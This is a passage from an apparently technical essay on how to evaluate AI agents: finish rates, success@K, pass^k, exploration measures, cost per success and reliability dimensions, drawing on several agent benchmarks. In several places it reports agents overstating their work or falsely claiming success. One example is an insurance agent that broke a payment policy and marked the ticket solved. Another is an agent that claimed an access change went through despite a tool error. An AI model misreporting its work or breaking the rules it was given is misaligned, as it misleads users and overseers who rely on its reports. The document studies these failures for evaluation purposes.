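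Resuming avoids that bias, but it lets a run exceed its original budget, so the score measures the chance of success within a larger one. If each retry comes with a full new allowance, an agent can use six times the original budget. The finish rate also moves towards 100% as more runs reach an answer, so an evaluator who wants to know how often the original budget was enough has to record the finish rate at the first cutoff.

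The retries are not extra runs in the sense of success@K either, because each one starts from the context that the last one left behind. Su and colleagues give a formula for attempts that depend on each other in this way. If $q_j$ is the probability that attempt $j$ fails when all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of success within K attempts is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{K} q_j .$$

If the attempts are independent, every $q_j$ equals $1-p$ and the formula reduces to $1-(1-p)^K$. But an agent that resumes after following a false lead for 50 steps still has those steps in its context, so it may be more likely to fail again than if it started fresh.

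The same study has some evidence that old context can hurt. The agent averaged 69.0% on four text-search benchmarks when it kept its whole history, and 73.7% when the scaffold deleted the older part each time the context reached 64,000 tokens. Su and colleagues suggest that deletion gives the agent a fresh attempt within the same run. Keeping everything also leaves less room in the context window, so the experiment does not isolate the harm from old context itself.

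### Context budget or ability?

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the harm truncation does. The study took 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service, with the attached files, and ran each one once on each of nine models in the same scaffold. Three language models then judged the 1,602 runs. A run counted as successful if at least two of them judged that the scientist would need no follow-up.

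| Ending | Runs | Mean score out of 10 | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped by itself | 1,354 | 6.70 | 47.4% |
| Context limit | 224 | 2.22 | 0% |
| Error | 14 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Ended during a tool call | 10 | 3.60 | 0% |

The finish rate was 84.5%, but only 47.4% of the finished runs succeeded, so the overall success rate was 40.1%.

The grading helps explain why none of the other runs succeeded. The judges saw a notice when a run had been cut off, and they had instructions to give no credit for work that might have followed. A scientist who receives half an analysis will also nearly always need to follow up. Still, the low average score suggests that most of these runs left little of value. When judges marked a run as truncated, they also reported missing output files 65% of the time, compared with 22.6% for all runs.

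By a slightly broader count, 258 runs were truncated, and 209 of them came from two models. Nemotron 3 Ultra was cut off in 64.6% of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8%, while the other seven models ranged from 0% to 11.2%. Dropping the truncated runs would raise Muse Spark's success rate from 17% to about 36% and move it above Gemini 3.6 Flash in the ranking, which had no truncated runs and a success rate of 25%.

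The two models may have scored badly because they lacked ability or because they ran out of room in their context windows. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that how fast a model fills its window matters more than the window's size. Size does not explain the difference between models. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.6 Flash both had windows of 1,048,576 tokens. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest window, at 262,144 tokens, but was cut off less often than Grok 4.5, which had 500,000. The judges found long loops of nearly identical failing commands in 30.5% of their assessments of Muse Spark, compared with 5.1% overall, and 26% of its tool calls produced errors.

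That makes Muse Spark's truncation look largely like a fault in how it works, but it doesn't show what either model would do with a larger window. Nemotron's success rate would stay at 9% if all its truncated runs still failed, and rise to about 74% if they all succeeded. The true figure is probably much closer to 9%, because runs that take unusually long are often stuck. Within seven of the nine models, runs with more turns tended to score lower, although the correlation for Nemotron was very weak, at −0.08.

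Only new runs with a larger budget could settle the question, and they sometimes reveal ability that a tight limit hides. The low score is still a fair basis for choosing an agent for the same setup, since using context efficiently is part of the job. Anyone estimating what the model could do with a larger budget should treat its truncated runs as unknown.

The scaffold can also reduce truncation without a larger window. Brueckner and colleagues recommend that it save intermediate files, so that a cutoff does not lose all the work. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a second model improved the scaffold while the coding agent was training. The second model added reading and search tools that return less text per call, and reminders to leave enough steps for checking and submission. The first set of changes, which also included better editing tools, raised the share of training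 runs that passed by 13.7% relative to the old scaffold. A finish rate therefore describes the whole agent, and it allows a fair comparison of models only if they share a scaffold.

### Stopping with work still open

Agents with the same high finish rate can have very different success rates. In *K-Bench*, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Gemini 3.6 Flash had any truncated runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 71% and Gemini 3.6 Flash had one of 25%. The judges also found that Gemini 3.6 Flash overstated the quality or completeness of its work in 68.2% of assessments, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

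Early stopping was the main problem in *BABA-Bench*. In one case, the agent has to get a new walker for a patient by finding out which insurance plan pays, obtaining a prescription and placing an order. Fourteen models each ran 47 such cases three times, and reached all the required outcomes in 921 of the 1,974 runs.

Of the incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent stopped early and only 21% because it reached the action limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped in a minority of cases at most. In 97% of the early stops, the agent had already carried out at least one operation, such as placing an order.

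Two of the models show that an agent with a higher finish rate can succeed less often. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the action limit, but it reached the required outcomes in only 38.3% of its runs. Muse Spark 1.2 used all 150 actions in a third of its runs and reached the outcomes in 52.5%.

A further experiment suggests why agents stopped. The developers gave these two models a sequence of steps known to work for each case. They measured how often a run reached every outcome without breaking a rule, for example by sharing records without consent. This rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark. Both models could do the work once they knew the steps, so many early stops probably happened because the agent couldn't find the next step. Simply telling it to keep going might turn early stops into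 runs that reach the limit.

Agents that stop early do not always claim to have succeeded. There were 744 early stops but only 233 reports that clearly claimed completion when the run had missed at least one outcome, so in at least about two-thirds of early stops, the agent did not clearly say that everything was done. Final reports may still mislead the people or programs that read them, because those 233 made up 32% of the 717 reports that clearly claimed completion. Such claims were correct 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 30% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures depend on reviewers' readings of the reports, and the first two reviewers agreed only moderately before others resolved their differences.

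### Reaching the goal without stopping

Agents can also fail by carrying on after they have completed the task. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated household robots in *Done, But Not Sure*. The agent sees only what is in front of it, gets no signal that an action has worked, and must end each run by reporting the state of the task. An agent asked to turn on a lamp may do so, fail to notice, and wander around the house until it runs out of steps.

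The evaluators check the simulated house and the report separately and compute two scores. The first, $W$, is the share of runs that end with the house in the required state. The second, $B$, is the share in which the report is also correct. The difference $W-B$ is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but got no credit under $B$ because it did not give a correct report.

Across 1,000 tasks, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. Doubao reported correctly in 37.1% of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 runs in which InternVL reached the goal, it never made a report and mostly kept moving around afterward. When agents reported correctly, they usually did so within one or two steps of reaching the goal. InternVL's problem was therefore mostly that it failed to report when it reached the goal,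 and a few extra steps would have been unlikely to help.

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models that Chen, Fang and colleagues examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress on the task. The agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report to end the run, but the experiment cannot show which.

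Finish rate would give a poor picture of these agents. Claude Sonnet 4 ended at least 91% of its runs with a report, and InternVL at most 34%, yet their success rates were 21.1% and 17.4%. InternVL reached the goal more often, in 39.9% of runs compared with 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference $W-B$ can also mislead. It was only 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4, largely because the agent reached the goal in so few runs.

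These results come from one simulator, and the required report may cause failures that a different interface would avoid. They do show that a benchmark requiring the agent to submit measures both doing the work and recognising that it is done, while one that checks only the final state measures just the first.

### When a higher finish rate is good news

Suppose a developer changes the agent in the four-task example and its finish rate goes up. The rise alone is hard to interpret, as three possible outcomes show.

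| Change | Finish rate | Success among finished runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 70% | 57.1% | 40% |
| Six truncated runs now finish, and three succeed | 85% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| Six truncated runs now end in a wrong submission | 85% | 47.1% | 40% |
| Every run now finishes, but two former successes stop too early | 100% | 35% | 35% |

The agent improves only in the first of these changes, even though its success rate among finished runs falls slightly. That rate often falls when an agent starts to finish harder tasks, because the newly finished runs succeed less often than the others, so a fall does not prove that the agent has become worse. The overall success rate, which counts truncated runs as failures, shows whether finishing more often has led to more successes.

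In the household experiment, Chen, Fang and colleagues gave the agents two extra signals, one when an object was too far away and one when the path was blocked. For Qwen3.6-27B, the share of runs that ran out of steps without a report fell by 17.6 percentage points. Correct reports rose by 12.1 points and false ones by 4.0, so most of the added reports were correct. For the version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before acting, unreported runs fell by 5.0 points, but false reports rose by 4.1 and correct ones by only 1.4.

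A lower finish rate can accompany an improvement. With the same signals, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 10.8 steps per run instead of 6.8. It finished less often, and the share of runs in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 percentage points. But the share with false reports fell by 23 points, and its success rate rose by 0.9 points.

Stopping earlier can be useful even when it produces no extra successes. If an agent detects that it is stuck after 20 steps, stops, and explains what remains undone, it saves another 80 steps and its user can take over sooner. This benefit depends on an accurate report. A user can see that a truncated run is incomplete, but may act on a false claim of success before discovering that the work is unfinished. To tell accurate reports from false ones, an evaluator has to compare what the agent reported with what it did, as well as count finished runs.

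## Does a high success@K mean that the agent explores well?

An agent explores when it tries something whose value it does not yet know, such as opening an unread file or testing a new idea about a bug. It exploits when it acts on what it has already learned. Language model researchers often use pass@k to measure exploration. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) states that a higher score "indicates stronger exploration ability", and *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses pass@k as a training reward for this reason.

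The argument depends on rare successes. According to *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), a model gets a high pass@1 by concentrating on the right answer, while pass@k with a larger k also counts correct solutions that the model rarely produces. A task that the agent solves with probability $p = 0.05$ scores 5% in pass@1 but 64% in success@20. The paper limits k to 32 because a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

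This makes sense for a model that answers in a single response, since it can only try something different by producing another answer. An agent can also explore within a run. Suppose a key lies in one of ten drawers. One agent opens a single random drawer and gives up, so its pass@1 is 10% and its success@5 is 41%. Another opens drawers until it finds the key, so it scores 100% on both. The second agent explores far better, but its score does not rise with K. Good exploration within a run raises pass@1, and a steep rise from pass@1 to success@K may mean that each run explores too little.

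### How many runs a first success takes

The increase in success@K with K does show how many independent runs it takes to find a solution. On a single task, the Kth run adds $p(1-p)^{K-1}$ to success@K, which is the chance that the first success comes on that run. If task C in the four-task example has a true $p$ of 0.1, the agent has a 41% chance of solving it within five runs, 65% within ten and 90% within 22.

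The expected number of runs to a first success follows from the chance that each run is needed. The first run always is, the second is needed with probability $1-p$, the third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on:

$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{p}.$$

The hardest tasks dominate the average of $1/p$ over a benchmark. If the true probabilities for tasks A to D are 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the expected numbers of runs are 1, 2, 10 and 100. The mean is 28, and task D accounts for 88% of the total. If task D had a probability of 0.001 instead, the mean would rise to 253, while success@5 would drop by only 1.1 points. Ten runs cannot distinguish these cases, because ten failures in a row are likely in both. If the agent can't do task D at all, the mean is infinite.

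Dividing 1 by pass@1 avoids the infinity, but the result, 2.5 here, is the average number of runs needed for a first success when the task is chosen at random for each run.

The mean number of runs needed can be infinite even when every task is solvable. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, success@K is $K/(K+1)$, so it reaches 90% at nine runs and 99% at 99. The mean is the sum of the failure rates after 0, 1, 2, ... runs, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... and grows without limit. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that if the distribution of $p$ follows a power law near zero, the failure rate at large K falls in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. The mean is then infinite whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less. A median over tasks is more stable. For the four tasks above, it is six runs, whichever of the two values task D has.

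### Two agents with a pass@1 of 50%

Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, and another always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but success@5 is 97% for the first and 50% for the second.

The first agent has a much higher success@K, but it may not be searching at all. If each task comes down to choosing between two settings, an agent that picks one at random without reading anything gets exactly the same score. The second agent may read every relevant file in every run and fail only on tasks that need a tool it lacks. A higher success@K therefore doesn't mean that an agent explores better, because the scores show only how the successes are spread over the tasks, and many ways of searching can produce the same spread.

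The same problem arises within a single task. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, split a model's success probability into its choice of approach and its success with that approach:

$$p=\sum_i \pi_i\theta_i .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that the agent chooses approach $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that it succeeds after choosing it. An agent that finds the right approach in 10% of its runs and always carries it out correctly has $p = 0.1$. So does an agent that always finds the right approach but carries it out correctly only 10% of the time. Both have the same success@K at every K, but only the first needs to explore better.

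Choraria and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice, using 1,024 hard mathematics problems and eight model versions from three families. With a budget of 16 attempts per problem, they compared fresh attempts with a method that picked six varied openings and spent the remaining attempts improving on failures. The second method mostly helped or made little difference to models trained further after pretraining, whose answers varied less. Base models, whose answers varied more, did about the same or worse with it. The models solved written problems without acting in an environment, so the result may not carry over to agents.

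More runs can also make up for failures unrelated to exploration. *Aegis* (2025) sorted agents' failures by cause and classed a failure as one of exploration if the agent did not gather information it needed, such as a file's location. These accounted for 30% of failures for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3. A new run may succeed because the agent finds a file it missed before, or because it finds the same file as before but avoids a careless mistake.

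### Steps, repetition and similar runs

Success@K gives the same credit to a run that succeeds in six steps as to one that needs 60, provided both stay within the budget. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore also counted turns in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, Battleship and Minesweeper, where better choices reveal the answer sooner. The training raised the success rate and reduced the average number of turns. In twenty questions, the drop in turns is more direct evidence of better exploration than the higher success rate, because an agent that asks more informative questions needs fewer of them.

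Counting repeated actions can show how an agent used its steps. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents move across a partly visible canvas and measures the share of moves that return to places already visited. In one of the harder settings, GPT-5.6-Terra made 61.4 moves on average, and 46.1% were revisits. Better notes can reduce this repetition. On the easier level, Gemini-3.6-Flash's revisit rate fell from 16.3% to 6.1% when it tracked its position with a grid map instead of free text.

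*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for hacking agents that face 40 vulnerable web services at once. The redundancy rate is the proportion of repeated observations. The paper also defines exploration efficiency as the number of targets solved divided by the number explored. That ratio can reward too little exploration, because an agent that explores only one easy target and solves it scores 100%.

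Repetition is useful when observations are unreliable. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five language models a fixed number of simulated laboratory tests with noisy results. With each test, a model could try a new candidate or re-test a promising one. Three models used most of their tests for re-testing. Another made the opposite mistake on an artificial set of candidates and trusted single readings. On that set, all five models made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy. A high or low rate of repetition is therefore hard to judge without knowing how noisy the observations are.

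Runs may also be nearly identical, even when they are independent. *Align While Search* (2025) recorded the action sequences of a GPT-4o-mini agent in search tasks and found that the number of distinct sequences was only 21% of the number of runs, even though the environment changed from run to run. With the paper's own method, the figure was 50%. An agent with a strong bias toward one plan will probably choose it again after a fresh start, because it has no record that the plan failed.

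In the ten-drawer example, an agent that opens one random drawer per run finds the key within ten runs 65% of the time, and needs ten runs on average. If it could remember which drawers it had opened, it would always find the key within ten runs and need 5.5 on average. Success@K does not measure search with memory across runs.

### Measures that look inside the run

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with pass@k and then looked for more direct evidence. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to success in a model's earlier attempts more likely. The tasks included Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, training raised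 pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call this exploration collapse.

As a remedy, they also trained the model before reinforcement learning to describe the current state of the game and predict the next one, using records of its own play with the true states filled in. After reinforcement learning, this model reached a pass@1 of 59.8% and a pass@8 of 69.5%.

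Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k is only an indirect sign of exploration, since a change in it can also come from the sampling temperature or from how similar the runs are. They therefore examined the states that the agents visited. If $U$ is the set of different states in all the runs, and $U^+$ contains those that lie on at least one successful run, the successful-path coverage ratio is

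$$\rho=\frac{|U^+|}{|U|}.$$

| Game | Training | Different states visited | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 40 | 0.125 |
| Sokoban | With preparation | 25 | 0.480 |
| FrozenLake | Ordinary | 32 | 0.281 |
| FrozenLake | With preparation | 23 | 0.783 |

On Sokoban, this means that 5 of the 40 states visited after ordinary training lay on a successful path, compared with 12 of 25 after the preparation. The better agents visited fewer states, but more of them were useful, and their action sequences differed more from each other. The gap between pass@1 and pass@8 would have suggested that the untrained model explored more, since its gap on Sokoban was 31 points and the prepared model's was only about 10.

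The ratio depends on success, so an agent that searches well but always fails at the last step scores zero. If an agent wanders through 30 states and then reaches the goal by chance, it gets credit for all 30. The numbers of states are also small, although 10 of 12 prepared FrozenLake training runs beat the ordinary one on this measure.

Evaluators can measure exploration separately from success by giving the agent no task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in three environments for up to 100 steps, told them only to explore, and measured how many predefined checkpoints they covered. Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, and 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks. This measures how much of an environment an agent finds when it has no goal, which may differ from how well it searches for a particular thing.

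Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, instead look for wasted moves. Their agents search for subtasks on a grid map that they see only as they move. They can complete some subtasks only after others. The subtasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge does not help.

At each step, the evaluators' program computes which cells are useful to reach. If none of the subtasks the agent has found is ready to complete, the agent must explore, and the useful cells are the unvisited ones bordering its path. If the final goal is ready, or no cells remain to explore, the agent must return to what it has found. In other cases it may do either. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful cell counts as an error.

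This rule alone would let an agent pace back and forth between two equally useful cells, because every move would bring it closer to one of them. When there is more than one useful cell, the program therefore also calculates a score for the stretch since the agent last made progress:

$$S=c+e+n .$$

Here $c$ is the number of loops in the path, $e$ is the number of times the agent has used the same connection between two cells beyond the second, and $n$ is the number of visits to the same cell beyond the second. A move that increases $S$ is an error. Walking into a dead end and back does not increase $S$, but passing through the same cell a third time does. The exploration error is the share of such errors among the steps where exploring was required or allowed, and the exploitation error is the share among the steps where acting on known subtasks was required or allowed.

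Park and colleagues tested 13 models on nine kinds of map with three random seeds each. Across models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 95% of the variation in success rates, while the logarithm of the exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. Part of this link comes from the design, since an agent has to find the subtasks before it can complete them. The link may also arise because stronger models are better at everything.

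Two agents can have the same success@K but explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, so their success@K would be 100% at any K. They explored about equally in the first half of their runs. After that, Claude tended to head straight for known targets, while Gemini kept visiting new cells on the way.

An agent can also seem to explore badly because it loses track of what it has seen. When Park and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a running summary of what it had already seen, with no new information, its success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9% and its exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030. In a separate test, they gave the subtasks meaningful names from a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, but Flash Lite's stayed at 25% and its exploration error went up. A score from a map with meaningless names may therefore be a poor predictor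 of how an agent performs when it can use what it knows about the world.

This method also requires a complete map to calculate the distance to each useful cell, and a software repository has no obvious equivalent. Two other approaches need a known best result or a reference strategy. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) calculates the best result achievable with what the agent discovered. If the best possible reward is 10, the agent's discoveries allow 7 and it collects 4, it lost 3 points through poor exploration and another 3 through poor use of its discoveries. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compares models with simple search programs given the same number of interactions, and the programs did better on every task. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled on a minor peak early and used most of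 its remaining interactions nearby.

### Time and cost per success

Users who need one success may care more about its cost than about how the agent searched. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate, so an agent that spends $2 per run and succeeds 25% of the time costs $8 per success. For an agent that never succeeds, the cost per success is infinite.

Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, apply the same idea to time and tokens. If $r$ is the success rate, and $x_s$ and $x_f$ are the average amounts that successful and failed runs use, the expected amount up to the first success is

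$$x_s+\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)x_f .$$

The last run succeeds, and on average $1/r-1$ failures come before it. This equals the average amount per run divided by $r$.

Jia and colleagues tested six agents on 15 versions of a puzzle in which a monkey has to move and climb boxes to reach a banana. Each agent attempted each version 100 times, with up to 300 steps per run. These are the results for three of the agents on the second version.

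| Agent | Success rate | Average time per run | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, acts without a separate reasoning stage | 86% | 46 s | 53 s |
| ReAct, reasons before every step | 87% | 233 s | 267 s |
| On-demand reasoning | 97% | 62 s | 64 s |

Basic and ReAct both have a success@5 of over 99.9%, but ReAct takes five times as long to reach a first success. Most of that difference came from slower steps rather than a longer search, since ReAct averaged 30.9 steps per run and Basic averaged 23.6. ReAct's extra reasoning was wasteful here, but it may have been necessary on the third, harder version, where Basic never succeeded and ReAct succeeded in 53% of its runs, with a time to success of about 34 minutes.

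### Why training needs both successes and failures

Success within a group of runs also matters in reinforcement learning, whether or not it reflects good exploration. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) points out that training can make a successful approach more likely only if the agent comes across it. Many methods have the agent attempt each task several times and compare each run's reward with the group's average. If one run in eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 1/8. The successful run is 7/8 above the average and the others are 1/8 below, so training favours what the successful run did. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every run's reward equals the average and the comparison gives no signal.

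A group of $G$ independent runs contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G .$$

This is success@G minus pass^G, the chance that all $G$ runs succeed. For groups of eight:

| $p$ | success@8 | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 33.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

At $p = 0.05$, about two-thirds of the groups contain only failures, and the agent learns nothing from the 8 runs in each. At $p = 0.95$, about two-thirds contain only successes. Of the two agents with a pass@1 of 50%, the one that succeeds half the time on every task produces mixed groups 99% of the time, while the one that always solves the same half of the tasks never produces any.

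Groups without failures can still be useful for training if the reward depends on more than success. Tajwar and colleagues gave a higher score to runs that solved the task in fewer turns, so a quick success could be paired with a slow one.

They also tried to spend fewer runs on tasks that offered little to learn. They measured a task's learning potential as the standard deviation of its reward divided by the mean, which equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$. This measure favours hard tasks and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, even though groups of runs containing both passes and failures then become very rare. In the experiment, however, the reward was based on the number of turns. The method estimated the potential of easy, medium and hard groups of twenty-questions topics from a few topics in each, then sampled more from the promising groups.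 After three rounds of training, it beat random selection by 1.4% in average success and 3.3% in pass@4.

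## Does success@K say how reliably the agent works?

An agent that succeeds in one run out of eight can still learn from that run, but a customer who asks it for a refund gets only one run. Success@K cannot show whether the agent would handle the refund properly every time, because it rises with K however erratic the agent is. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, is a better guide. Averaged over the tasks, it is

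$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i^{\,k}.$$

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and changes orders or flight bookings in a database while following a written policy. Every run of a task starts with the same customer instructions, policy and database, so results vary only because the two models' messages differ between runs. Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suitable for tasks like programming, where tests can identify a good solution, and pass^k suitable for work that has to go right each time.

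### Why the two measures move apart

The estimator for pass^k counts groups of runs, as the one for success@K does. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the share of groups of k that contain only successes is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

In the four-task example, all 252 groups of five on task A contain only successes. Only one group on task B does, and none on tasks C and D do. Averaging across the four tasks gives a pass^5 of 25.1%, compared with a pass@1 of 40% and a success@5 of 62.4%.

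The chance that all $k$ runs succeed, $p^k$, is at most $p$, the chance that a single run succeeds, because multiplying a probability by itself cannot make it larger. For the same reason, the chance that every run fails, $(1-p)^k$, is at most $1-p$, so the chance of at least one success is at least $p$. These inequalities hold for every task, so they also hold when each of the three chances is averaged over tasks.

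More runs give the agent more chances both to succeed and to fail, so as K grows, success@K rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can solve at all, while pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails. At $p = 0.9$, success@5 is 99.999%, pass^5 is 59% and pass^20 is 12%.

Pass^k also depends on how successes are spread across tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the shop tasks in *τ-bench* and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so most of the 25% must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time.

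### Eighteen models on 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* measured how much these scores differ for current models. Its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, covers retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent has to look up records and policies, question a simulated user who gives some facts only when asked, and make the right changes in a database. Eighteen models attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times. These are the results for four of them.

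| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) |

The last two columns differ because the paper puts the observed success rate $c/n$ into $p^k$, which overstates pass^k on average. The paper uses this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so gives little information about hard tasks. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. The published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals that share, although the paper's formula should give a higher number, so the last column is the better basis for comparison.

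The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. Claude Opus 5 came first on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20. Kimi-K3 came sixth on pass@1 and first on pass@20. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20.

Astra and Kimi-K3 make the clearest comparison because their average success rates are within a percentage point of each other. Astra always succeeded or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 did so on only 99 and had mixed results on the other 408. With 20 attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, Kimi-K3 would solve 116 more tasks than Astra. But going by these runs, a company that needed the same request to succeed 20 times in a row could rely on Astra for 163 more tasks than Kimi-K3.

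*SEATauBench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests in Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from average success by dividing pass^k by pass@1. The ratio is the chance that, if one run on a randomly chosen task succeeds, the next k − 1 runs on that task all succeed too. For k = 20, the unbiased figures above give ratios of 0.78 for Astra, 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. So Astra is the most consistent of the three on tasks where it succeeds, although Claude Opus 5 succeeds more often. A weak agent can also have a high ratio, since one that always solves a single task and never solves any other scores 1.

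A smaller k makes the test much easier. On *E-Bench* (2026), whose tasks also require exact changes to stored data, Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, while GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%. Kimi-K3 scored higher on both measures, but three runs per task would give little warning of how it might do over 20.

Faults unrelated to the agent also lower pass^20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts failed connections and other system errors as failed runs. If such errors caused 1% of runs to fail at random, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^20 of 82%, while its pass@20 would stay at practically 100%.

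### Failed runs that look complete

Many of the failed runs on ThinkingBox-Bench would have looked fine to the user. The paper examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent ended the conversation with a completion marker and no open question, so these runs would count as finished. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67% the last tool response contained no explicit error either.

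The checks found unintended changes to the database in 43% of the failures and missing changes in 25%. In one run, a car-insurance customer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The policy allowed someone with her status two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent looked up her history, found that she had already had two, and granted a third anyway. Every tool call that changed a record worked, and the agent marked her support ticket as solved and told her the new due date.

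In another case, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The tool returned an error, but the agent told him it had updated his access. An evaluator who read only the final messages would probably have passed both runs.

Scores on the benchmark can also overstate reliability, because on 477 of the 507 tasks the grader checks only the database and ignores the agent's last message. An agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly can pass all 20 runs of such a task, so a high pass^20 does not guarantee that the agent's reports are accurate.

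### Repeating a task and facing new ones

Pass^k measures whether the agent can do one task several times, but an agent at work usually meets a different task each time. If an evaluator picks five tasks at random from the four-task example, with repeats allowed, and runs each once, the chance that all five runs succeed is $0.4^5$, or 1%. Pass^5 is 25.1% because it gives full credit for task A, which the agent never fails. For a series of tasks drawn at random, the right calculation is pass@1 to the power of k, even though the same pooling gave wrong answers for success@K.

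Astra is far ahead of Kimi-K3 on pass^20, but their pass@1 scores are similar, so they are about equally likely to get through a series of randomly chosen tasks without an error. Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that will handle the same few requests repeatedly.

Conditions also change outside a benchmark. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues draw on aircraft and nuclear plant engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions, with 12 measures in total.

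| Dimension | Question | What the measures compare |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, actions and costs across runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with and without tool faults, new data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence and actual success |
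| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how badly |

They measure consistency of results by averaging $(2p_i-1)^2$ over the tasks, using observed success rates for $p_i$. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The four-task agent averages 0.66, and it scores 1 on task D even though it never solves it. Scoring consistent failure as highly as consistent success makes the measure independent of the average success rate, but a high value is desirable only if the agent also succeeds often.

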